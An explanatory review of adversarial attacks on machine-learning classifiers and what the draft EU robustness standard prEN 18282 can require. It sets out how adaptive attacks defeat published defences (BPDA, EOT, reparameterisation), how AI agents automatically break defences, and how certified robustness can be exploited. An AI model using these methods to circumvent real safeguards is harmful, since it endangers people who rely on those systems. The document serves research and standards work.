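# Adversarial machine learning research and the case against fixed robustness standards

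## Adversarial attacks and the European standard that must address them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The field took shape around image classifiers in the 2010s, when researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate model give a wrong answer. It has since spread to language models, malware filters and medical software. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to such attacks. The European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, that providers will be able to use to show that they have met this requirement. Such a standard is hard to write because most published defences have failed once an attacker adapted to them, and attackers can change their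 methods at any time, while the text of a standard stays the same until its next revision.

### Attacks, knowledge and adaptation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to detect kidney cancer in images of stained tissue. The network combines the colour values of all the pixels into a score and flags the slide if the score passes a threshold. An attacker with access to the image files shifts each value in a cancerous slide by one or two steps out of 255. The slide looks the same to a pathologist, but its score falls below the threshold and the network classifies it as healthy.

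How much this should worry the hospital depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker might be able to edit files on a server without having access to the network itself, while a disgruntled engineer might have a full copy of it. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), sorts attacks under much the same headings (goals, capabilities, knowledge) in a draft taxonomy open for comment until 18 December.

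In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its parameters and its defence. The attacker can compute whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would push the model towards error, adjust all the pixels accordingly, and repeat. Several ready-made programs do this. An auditor who runs one of them with the same settings against every system is using a static attack. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against the particular defence under test.

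An auditor can know everything about a system without adapting the attack to it. Suppose the hospital adds a filter that blurs each image before the network receives it. An auditor who has every parameter of the network and the filter might still run last year's attack program, whose fine-grained changes the blur removes. An adaptive attacker would look for changes that survive the blur.

### Worst-case loss and Kerckhoffs' principle

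Ordinary testing measures an average. Write L(f(x), y) for the loss, a number that grows as the output of the model f on the input x departs from the right answer y, and average it over a sample of slides. For a system under attack the quantity of interest is the worst-case loss:

E [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum runs over every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the attacker's change, ‖δ‖ is its size as measured by a chosen distance, and ε is the norm bound, the limit on that size. Each slide contributes the largest loss that any permitted change could cause. The expected value, E, is the average of these losses over the slides that the system will process in use.

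A tester cannot estimate this by adding random noise to the slides, even with more computing power. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. In a simplified model, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights all of the same magnitude. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights moves each number in the direction that lowers the score, and all 150,528 small effects add up. Random changes of the same size raise the score in some places and lower it in others, so they nearly cancel. Their typical net effect is smaller than the attacker's by a factor of about 388, the square root of 150,528. The chance that a random change achieves even a tenth of the attacker's effect is below one in 10³⁰⁰. Real networks are not weighted sums, but many of them behave nearly like one under very small changes, so the gap carries over.

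So an evaluator has to search for the harmful change, and an attack is exactly such a search. Whatever loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst case. An attack that succeeds shows that the model is weak; an attack that fails shows that this search, with this much effort, came up empty. (Certified robustness approaches the maximum from the other side, by proof.)

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about the system except the key, because a leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design. Researchers who evaluate machine learning defences apply the same principle and assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the training method and the defence. This is pessimistic for some systems, since an outsider may only be able to send inputs and observe outputs. But staff leave, files leak,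 and an outsider who can make enough queries can often build a usable copy of the model. If a public standard requires a specific defence, every attacker can also learn which defence to expect, although this is an inference and not something the researchers set out to argue.

### Article 15 and the draft standard

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or medical devices, to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article contains no parameters, metrics or thresholds of acceptability, and that the Act has the Commission work with others to develop benchmarks, which implies that none are settled yet.

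Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, adversarial examples or model evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The paragraph does not specify how much resistance to these attacks is enough.

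A harmonised standard is supposed to fill that gap. The European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request, and once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A provider may comply by other means, but must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption. Whatever evidence of resilience is sufficient under the standard is therefore likely to become what most providers must in practice provide to comply with the law.

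European institutions took up the subject before the Act existed. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) in March of that year. In May, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one. Their draft cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, appeared in May 2026.

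The standard's statement of scope repeats the list in Article 15(5) almost word for word, then goes further than the law by including "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution adequately achieves a given goal. Two of the principles in the introduction are in tension with this addition. Under Principle 3, techniques and tools are still evolving and are not equally mature for every type of system, so a provider who cannot reasonably implement a specific technique may use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. According to Principle 4, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Its aim is proportionate mitigation in line with the state of the art.

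Principle 4 is a concession that any researcher in the field would make. Principle 3 is harder to reconcile with objective criteria. If a criterion concerns a technique, it stops applying when the provider replaces that technique. A criterion that concerns an effect can cover both the technique and its replacement, but then somebody has to measure the effect, and the effect that matters is the worst-case loss. In addition, the provider assesses its own system for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, so the same organisation may both write the justification and accept it.

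The clauses most relevant to adversarial attacks concern measures and testing. Clause 10.3, on adversarial attacks or model evasion, has a sub-clause for each of the five verbs of Article 15(5), from "Prevent" to "Control". Clause 10.6, on threats related to generative AI models, has no such subdivision and takes up about a page, although CEN-CENELEC define both direct and indirect prompt injection, attacks that place instructions in text a language model processes. Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, includes a sub-clause headed "Attacker knowledge assumptions", where one would look for Kerckhoffs' principle. Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", must be short, because it shares a single page with two other testing clauses and the opening of clause 12. The definitions contain no numbers. The draft describes an adversarial example as involving a "small perturbation" and behaviour that is "significantly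 different and unwanted", so any norm bound has to come from a later clause or from the provider.

The draft went out for enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. In Germany the enquiry ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for the draft from DIN, the German standards body. prEN 18282 was still in development three months later, when the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, listed one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management. The history of that standard shows some of the steps that remain. Luxembourg's standards portal listed it as published in July, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), but the Commission did not announce its citation in the Official Journal until 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión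 Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026). For prEN 18282, the CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry, as it stood in June, gave a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027.

The EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU law already regulates. The missing standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament timeline.

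CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional decision of October 2025 that shortens the procedure. A standard that gets a positive result at enquiry skips the formal vote, and the comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a weak test that an expert found in the draft last summer may remain in the first published edition. If the Commission cites that edition, complying with it would give a presumption of conformity, despite the weak test, until the standard is revised.

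### Four forms of requirement

The requirement can take four forms, and the form determines what would count as a weak test. The simplest form names a defence that the provider must use, such as including adversarial examples in the training data or filtering the inputs. An auditor can confirm that the defence is present by checking the documentation in an afternoon, but this does not show whether it works.

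A pass mark on a fixed set of attacks does measure an effect. The clause would list the attacks and their strengths and cap the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack reaches its goal. For the hospital's network, the cap might be 5 per cent of slides misread under six listed attacks. Two laboratories could repeat the test and get much the same figure, which is probably what most people mean by an objective criterion. But every attack on the list is static, because the committee chose it without seeing the defence, so the figure is only a lower bound on the success rate a determined attacker could achieve.

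Under a proven-bound requirement, a model must have certified robustness for at least a stated share of test inputs. Certified robustness is a proof that no change to an input within a stated norm bound alters the model's prediction. New attacks cannot overturn the proof within that bound, but real attackers may not stay within it.

Finally, a standard can require providers to test adaptively and justify the result. They would have to write down a threat model, have competent people attack the finished system with full knowledge of its defences, report the findings, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. New attacks would not make this requirement obsolete, because testers would have to use them. However, results would be harder to compare across systems, because they depend on the testers' skill and effort, and a poor test can make a weak system look strong.

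A named defence, a pass mark and a proven bound are all fixed requirements, because they are written into the standard and stay the same until it is revised. A duty to test adaptively fixes the procedure but lets testers choose the attacks. The headings of prEN 18282 do not show which kind of requirement the draft uses. "Acceptance criteria", for example, could mean a numerical pass mark or a written justification.

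The Commission's instructions lean towards the fixed forms. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for concrete, verifiable technical specifications, including testing procedures, and that the checklist for assessing harmonised standards requires mandatory passages to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. In the same request, the Commission also asked that standards take account of a system's purpose and context, and offer at least a range of technical options.

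### Robustness in context

Tamponi and colleagues take up that last demand. Writing about robustness in general, six months before the draft appeared, they argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. One has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances it should withstand ("robustness to what"), and both depend on the use, the data and the model. For example, a self-driving car needs protection from adversarial attacks, but an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus spreads may not.

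Their best evidence is a comparison of two outwardly similar systems, both of which use convolutional neural networks, the standard architecture for images, to detect disease. Researchers tested the kidney-cancer system with six adversarial attacks at three strengths each and reported the attack success rates. The other system looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, because the likely problem was a change in patient population, not a deliberate attack. A single robustness test for medical imaging would have been irrelevant to one of the two systems. Two cases cannot show how common such differences are, but they are enough to reject the idea of one pass mark for all high-risk AI.

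Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards instead of one general standard. Horizontal standards would set shared principles and terms across all sectors. Domain-specific standards would list the relevant disturbances for each field and guide the choice of tests. Beneath these, the standards bodies would keep a repository of recommended practices and benchmarks, open to proposals from providers and updated between revisions of the standards. Tamponi and colleagues include these updates because they expect static standards to lead people to use obsolete methods.

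The proposal deals well with variety between systems but less well with attackers who adapt to a defence. Even a standard for kidney-cancer slides alone, with its own list of attacks and pass mark, would face attackers who study the particular defence that passed. The repository would help testers learn of new attacks sooner. However, its entries would be informative only, and the presumption of conformity attaches to the harmonised standard, so a provider who met the older text and ignored the repository would keep the legal benefit. The repository also could not contain an adaptive attack on a new defence, because nobody can build that attack until the defence exists.

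## Why published defences keep failing against adaptive attacks

Most adaptive attacks on image classifiers start from one general method, and many failed defences have interfered with that method without making the model any harder to fool. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss (how fast it rises as each pixel changes) and takes a small step in that direction. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the step in roughly this form:

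xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · normalize(∇L(f(xᵢ), y)) )

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps and α is the step size. Normalising gives every step the same length, however steep the slope is. If a step leaves the norm bound, Proj moves the image back inside it. After perhaps 1,000 steps, the attacker submits the result. The best-known version, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the bound.

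A gradient-based attack works only if the gradient points towards a harmful change to the input. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe defences that stop the gradient from guiding the attack but leave the model vulnerable to the same changes. They call this effect obfuscated gradients, distinguish three types, and give a technique for overcoming each.

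### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

A shattered gradient is one that does not exist or is wrong, usually because the defence contains a step that cannot be differentiated, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds a single input number x to the nearest 0.1 to get u, and the model computes 2u − 1.1 and changes its answer when the result turns positive. At x = 0.52, u is 0.5 and the result is −0.1. A tiny change to x leaves u at 0.5, so the gradient is zero. A standard attack then has no direction to move in, so it stalls and the tester records that the defence held.

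An attacker who knows about the rounding keeps it when computing the model's output, but treats it as the identity (u = x) when computing the gradient. The gradient is now 2, so the attacker increases x. A step of 0.05 takes x to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6. The model's output becomes 0.1, and the class flips.

Rounding leaves the class boundary at x = 0.55, where it would be without the defence, because u jumps from 0.5 to 0.6 at that point.

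Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation only on the backward pass, where the gradient is computed. The identity function is often a good enough approximation, because a filter that cleans up images returns an image close to its input. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

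Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness. One such defence resized each image to a random size and put it at a random position on a blank background. A change that fools the model at one size and position may fail at the next. The attacker's answer is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws t:

∇E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]

The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Their scheme allows 12,528 combinations of size and position, but EOT needs only a sample of them at each step. EOT cut the model's accuracy to zero, compared with 32.8 per cent under the designers' own strongest attack.

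Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence repeats a computation many times, for instance in a loop that gradually cleans an image before the model classifies it. The gradient through such a loop is a product with one factor per pass. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000, so the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. The attacker can avoid this by reparameterising the problem. If g is the cleaning loop, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose images the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z instead of over images and leave the loop out of the gradient calculation.

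### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues. They tested the nine accepted defences whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model stated in each paper. The accuracy of one defence, which transformed images before classifying them, fell from over 60 per cent in its designers' tests to zero under the new attack.

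Some defences' original results already showed signs that the attacks used to test them were faulty. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent under a white-box attack but only 67 per cent under a black-box attack, which used images built against a different model. A white-box attacker knows more about the model and should never do worse, so the attack was evidently malfunctioning. With BPDA, accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms: a one-step attack may beat one with many steps, random search may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, or a larger norm bound may fail to raise the success rate.

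The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. In the version by Madry and colleagues, each round of training runs PGD against the current model and then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered images:

min over θ of E [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part is the worst-case loss, so this training works directly on the quantity that an attacker tries to raise. Athalye and colleagues attacked the model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a norm bound of about 8 colour steps out of 255. The model kept 47 per cent accuracy, and its designers' claim held up. The claim made for the other adversarially trained defence also held up, but it was for only 16 per cent accuracy at about half that norm bound.

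### Adaptive tests that did not adapt enough

Defences kept failing even after testing habits improved. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, almost all of which had gone through such tests, and circumvented every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported on every defence they selected. All but one of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

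The attackers needed new techniques in 2018, but by 2020 the existing ones were enough. Even so, no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Many designers had tested their defences with attacks that had beaten earlier ones, without considering how those attacks needed to change.

A common fault in testing these defences was using a loss function that did not reliably track whether the model erred. Suppose one permitted change cuts the probability of the right answer to 0.3 and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong answers, at under 0.08 each. The model still answers correctly. Another change leaves the right answer at 0.45 but raises one wrong answer to 0.5, so the model errs. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, so it is higher for the first change, and even a perfect search for the highest loss would miss the successful attack.

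The pattern has continued. In 2024 two researchers proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network through a special voting rule. It did well against AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks that runs without manual tuning. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then built an adaptive attack in stages, with these results on 100 CIFAR-10 images:

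| Attack | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, built on a copy without the voting rule | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and another loss function | 11.3% |

No stage required a new idea. An auditor who stopped at AutoAttack would have reported more than five times the accuracy that remained after the last attack.

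Adaptive attacks can also contain errors. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found a bug in the first version of this attack that allowed changes ten times larger than the norm bound. The figures above come from the corrected attack, for which Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and evaluated them with a separate program. Any standard that relied on adaptive testing would need a similar check on the testers' work.

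### What adversarial training has achieved

Adversarial training has made steady progress. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly under attack. In April 2026, the best model on its CIFAR-10 list had a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent and classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The 2018 model of Madry and colleagues scores 44.04 per cent on the same list. The leading model uses a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still lists it first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97 per cent under AutoAttack for a model that was also adversarially trained but is not on the list.

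The best models now withstand known attacks on about three quarters of the images, while the 2018 model withstood them on fewer than half. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that stronger attacks may yet lower these scores, and that networks remain far less robust than human vision.

Making a model more robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared RobustBench models with ordinary ones. Among the 41 CIFAR-10 models that used the same kind of norm bound and had an exact counterpart, adversarial training lowered this accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points. If the hospital's kidney-cancer network lost a similar amount, the added errors would affect patients whose slides nobody had tampered with. A standard that set a minimum for robust accuracy alone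 could make such a system worse for most of the people it serves.

The second entry on the list shows how a pass mark can mislead. It adds a component to the leading model and scores 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, higher than the leader. When evaluators used BPDA to get around that component, the score fell to 73.10 per cent, below the leader's. A requirement of 74 per cent under AutoAttack would therefore have passed the second model and failed the first, although the best available evidence puts the first ahead. Another entry, lower on the list, fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when evaluators added attacks built against the model it was based on.

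The RobustBench leaderboard can incorporate such corrections because its maintainers publish the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive evaluations, to keep designers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack. The leaderboard normally excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop, since these often hamper gradient attacks without adding much robustness. A standard that adopted AutoAttack without this restriction would apply it to defences that the leaderboard deliberately excludes.

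### Whether a standard could prescribe the right test

One could reply that these are failures of testing, and that a committee could now write a standard for proper testing that requires BPDA for rounding, EOT for randomness and a check for each known symptom of obfuscated gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is the closest existing text to such a standard, and includes a long checklist by some of the field's most experienced evaluators.

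They wrote it for researchers and reviewers, and they warn against using it to decide whether an evaluation is sufficient. They argue that robustness is a negative goal, because the designer has to show that no attack works, whereas an attacker needs only one that does. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those attacks to older defences. The items on the checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient". If the checklist were a mandatory test, some of the strongest defences, including that of Madry and colleagues, would fail it, and some completely ineffective ones would probably pass.

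Carlini and colleagues also expected new flaws to replace the common ones of 2019, and promised to update their checklist. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues described the mismatch between loss function and goal as a deeper problem than the hard-to-optimise losses that earlier work had exposed. The checklist covers this mismatch in one line, an instruction to change the loss function "as appropriate", and following it correctly takes the same expertise as designing the attack.

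Parts of the checklist would still make sensible minimum conditions in a standard, although this is an inference, not something the checklist proposes. A provider could have to state a threat model, assume that the attacker knows the defence, and report accuracy on unaltered inputs. The checklist also recommends scoring each input by the attack that works best on it, which matters for any cap on success rates. Suppose a standard lists six attacks and allows the hospital's network to misread at most 5 per cent of slides under each. If each attack fools the network on a different 5 per cent, the network passes every test, but an attacker with a copy of it can try all six attacks on every slide and succeed on 30 per cent. A standard can specify this way of scoring in advance, but it cannot fix the choice of attacks in advance.

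### Automated attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to each defence. If so, a duty to test adaptively would depend on a few experts. Since 2020, however, AI agents that read code, run experiments and revise their own programs have begun to do this tuning.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples. An agent receives a defence's code, a norm bound and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that fool the model. The first version, from March 2025, counted an attack as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images. The benchmark has 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises and 51 implementations from real research projects. In the final version, published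 in July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the exercises but only 37 per cent of the real defences. The best single agent reported for the real defences broke 30 per cent, up from 21 per cent in March.

In the March version, agents failed mainly because they never found a way round obfuscated gradients or because they got stuck on messy or outdated software. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one programming library, but difficulty with old software is weak evidence of how well a defence would hold. The agents also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so 37 per cent is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what current agents can do. An attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, far less than a specialist's time.

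*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents produced attack programs against language models, mostly by recombining and tuning known methods, and that these programs outperformed more than thirty existing ones. It argues that such automated attack research should become the minimum bar for evaluating defences. The result fits the 2020 finding that evaluators already had the tools they needed but had failed to tune them. It also narrows the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because an agent can write a different program for each new defence, although a fixed program still cannot adapt itself to all of them.

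A standard could require a provider to give a capable automated agent the system's code and a stated budget, and to report the strongest attack the agent found. This would be a middle course between listing attacks and imposing a general duty to hire experts. Two laboratories might still get different results, and the agent would need updating, because a test that named a particular model would soon be too weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences for language models, finds automated evaluation "effective but not robust" and warns designers against treating such attacks as a target. If a provider could keep adjusting its defence until the prescribed agent failed, the agent would become another static attack.

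## What certified robustness guarantees and what it leaves out

Even a thorough attack can miss a harmful change. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a small digit classifier in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran PGD on an image of an eight, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, and the network still classified the result as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same norm bound that the network classified as a two.

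Exhaustive search takes far too long on large networks, so certified robustness relies on proof. The proof covers every change within the norm bound, so new attacks cannot overturn it. Most certification methods are conservative and may fail to certify an input even when no harmful change exists within the bound. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies, is therefore a lower bound on its accuracy against an attacker who stays within the norm bound.

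### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used method for certifying large networks is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work builds on. The guarantee measures changes by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value.

Suppose the hospital applies randomized smoothing to its kidney-cancer network. The system makes many copies of a slide image and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The network classifies each noisy copy, and the system returns the class with the most votes.

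To certify the result, the system needs a lower limit pA on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and an upper limit pB on the probability of any other class. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates them from the votes. If about 9,100 of 10,000 copies come out as "cancer", the true probability is at least 0.9 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which leaves at most 0.1 for "healthy". The certified radius is

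r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula works because altering the slide shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the network receives nearly the same mix of copies, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case over all possible networks. A change of size ‖δ‖ can lower the winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) but no further. In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves "cancer" with at least 75 per cent of the vote. Its share can fall to 50 per cent, a tie with the other class, only when the change reaches 0.64.

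The calculation uses only the votes and requires no assumption about the network, so obfuscated gradients, which caused many attacks to fail, do not affect it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is the largest anyone can certify from the vote probabilities alone.

The certificate applies to the voting system, not to the network alone, so the hospital would have to run the vote on every slide. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, needed about 14 seconds on one graphics card to certify one image using 10,000 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method nearly ten times faster. The guarantee is also statistical, so at 99.9 per cent confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong.

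### Certificates without sampling

Interval bound propagation avoids both the sampling and the statistical error. Gowal and colleagues replace each input value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, then compute the range of values each unit in the network could take. A prediction is certified if the lowest possible score for the right class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class. This takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, but the intervals ignore how units depend on each other. If two units always carry the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, subtracting one from the other always gives 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1. These overestimates build up over the layers, so the network needs special training to keep the bounds tight. With this training, Gowal and colleagues verified 32 per cent of CIFAR-10 images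 against changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 per value. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they verified 6 per cent against changes of a single step. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, add that this family of methods restricts the choice of architecture and needs memory and time that grow with the model, whereas smoothing works with almost any network.

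A third approach limits the change in a network's output to at most K times the change in its input. If the sign of a two-class network's score f(x) decides the class, then no input change smaller than |f(x)|/K can flip the answer. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid K, but it is usually far too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds networks from layers that preserve or shrink distances, which keeps K at 1, and scales the design to two billion parameters.

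### How much current systems can certify

A radius of 0.64 is small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, on a scale from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 0.0017 per value, or 0.42 of a step on a 255-step scale. An attacker who shifts every value of a slide by one step moves it a distance of 1.52, which is outside the radius. A sticker that changes a 20 by 20 patch by 0.5 in all three colours moves the image a distance of √(1,200 × 0.25), about 17, or 27 times the radius.

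More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to classify. The best recent smoothing systems reduce this difficulty by using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean each copy before classification. Sun and colleagues tested this technique at two noise levels against their own method, which chooses a noise level for each image. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

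| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best noise level for each radius | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, σ = 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, σ = 1.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, noise chosen per image | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, no sampling | – | 22.4 | – |

The zero results from the sampling. Even if the model assigns all 10,000 copies to the same class, the lower confidence limit on pA is about 0.9993, so with σ = 0.5 the largest radius the formula can give is about 1.6.

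These figures clearly improve on those from 2019, and they hold against every attack within the radius. But a guarantee against a one-step change to every value requires a radius of 1.52, and at 1.5 the best system that Sun and colleagues tested certifies 34.8 per cent of images. Results look better on the small CIFAR-10 images, of which Hu and colleagues certify 81.7 per cent at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8 per cent at 0.42.

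### Changes outside the norm bound

Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. A malware author, for example, can rewrite most of a program as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 guide to evaluation that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited", but still considered them "a useful exercise". They reasoned that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, even though withstanding small changes doesn't guarantee that it will withstand such an attacker.

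A requirement that gives a radius must also name the distance, or the radius is meaningless. Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting a certificate from one distance to another. For the hospital's slides, a Euclidean radius shrinks by a factor of 388 when the attacker's limit applies to each value separately, so a radius of 0.64 becomes less than half a step.

An attacker can also exploit the certificate itself. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for changes that are large in Euclidean distance but hard to see, such as smooth shifts in brightness that preserve the colour balance. They tuned each change on hundreds of noisy copies of the image at once, so that the classifier would assign the copies the same wrong class. In one case, a smoothed classifier mislabelled the altered photograph with a certified radius of 0.24, compared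 with 0.13 for the original.

The guarantee holds in this case, because every image within 0.24 of the altered photograph gets the same label. But that label is wrong, and the original photograph lies outside that distance. The case was not typical of ImageNet, where altered images had a smaller average radius than natural ones at σ = 0.5 (0.38 against 0.61), although the attack tried only ten target classes. On CIFAR-10, altered images had the larger average radius at all four noise levels. A hospital that accepted only slides with a radius of at least 0.2 could therefore reject a genuine slide and accept its manipulated copy.

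### Stable predictions and correct predictions

Cullen and colleagues conclude from such cases that a certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class stays the same, but does not establish that the prediction is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula would give every input a certified radius of 0.34, even if that class were "healthy" and the input came from a cancer patient.

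Some researchers argue that the word "guarantee" can encourage users to drop other precautions, and that certification may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples, so only people with trusted access to the model should see the certificates.

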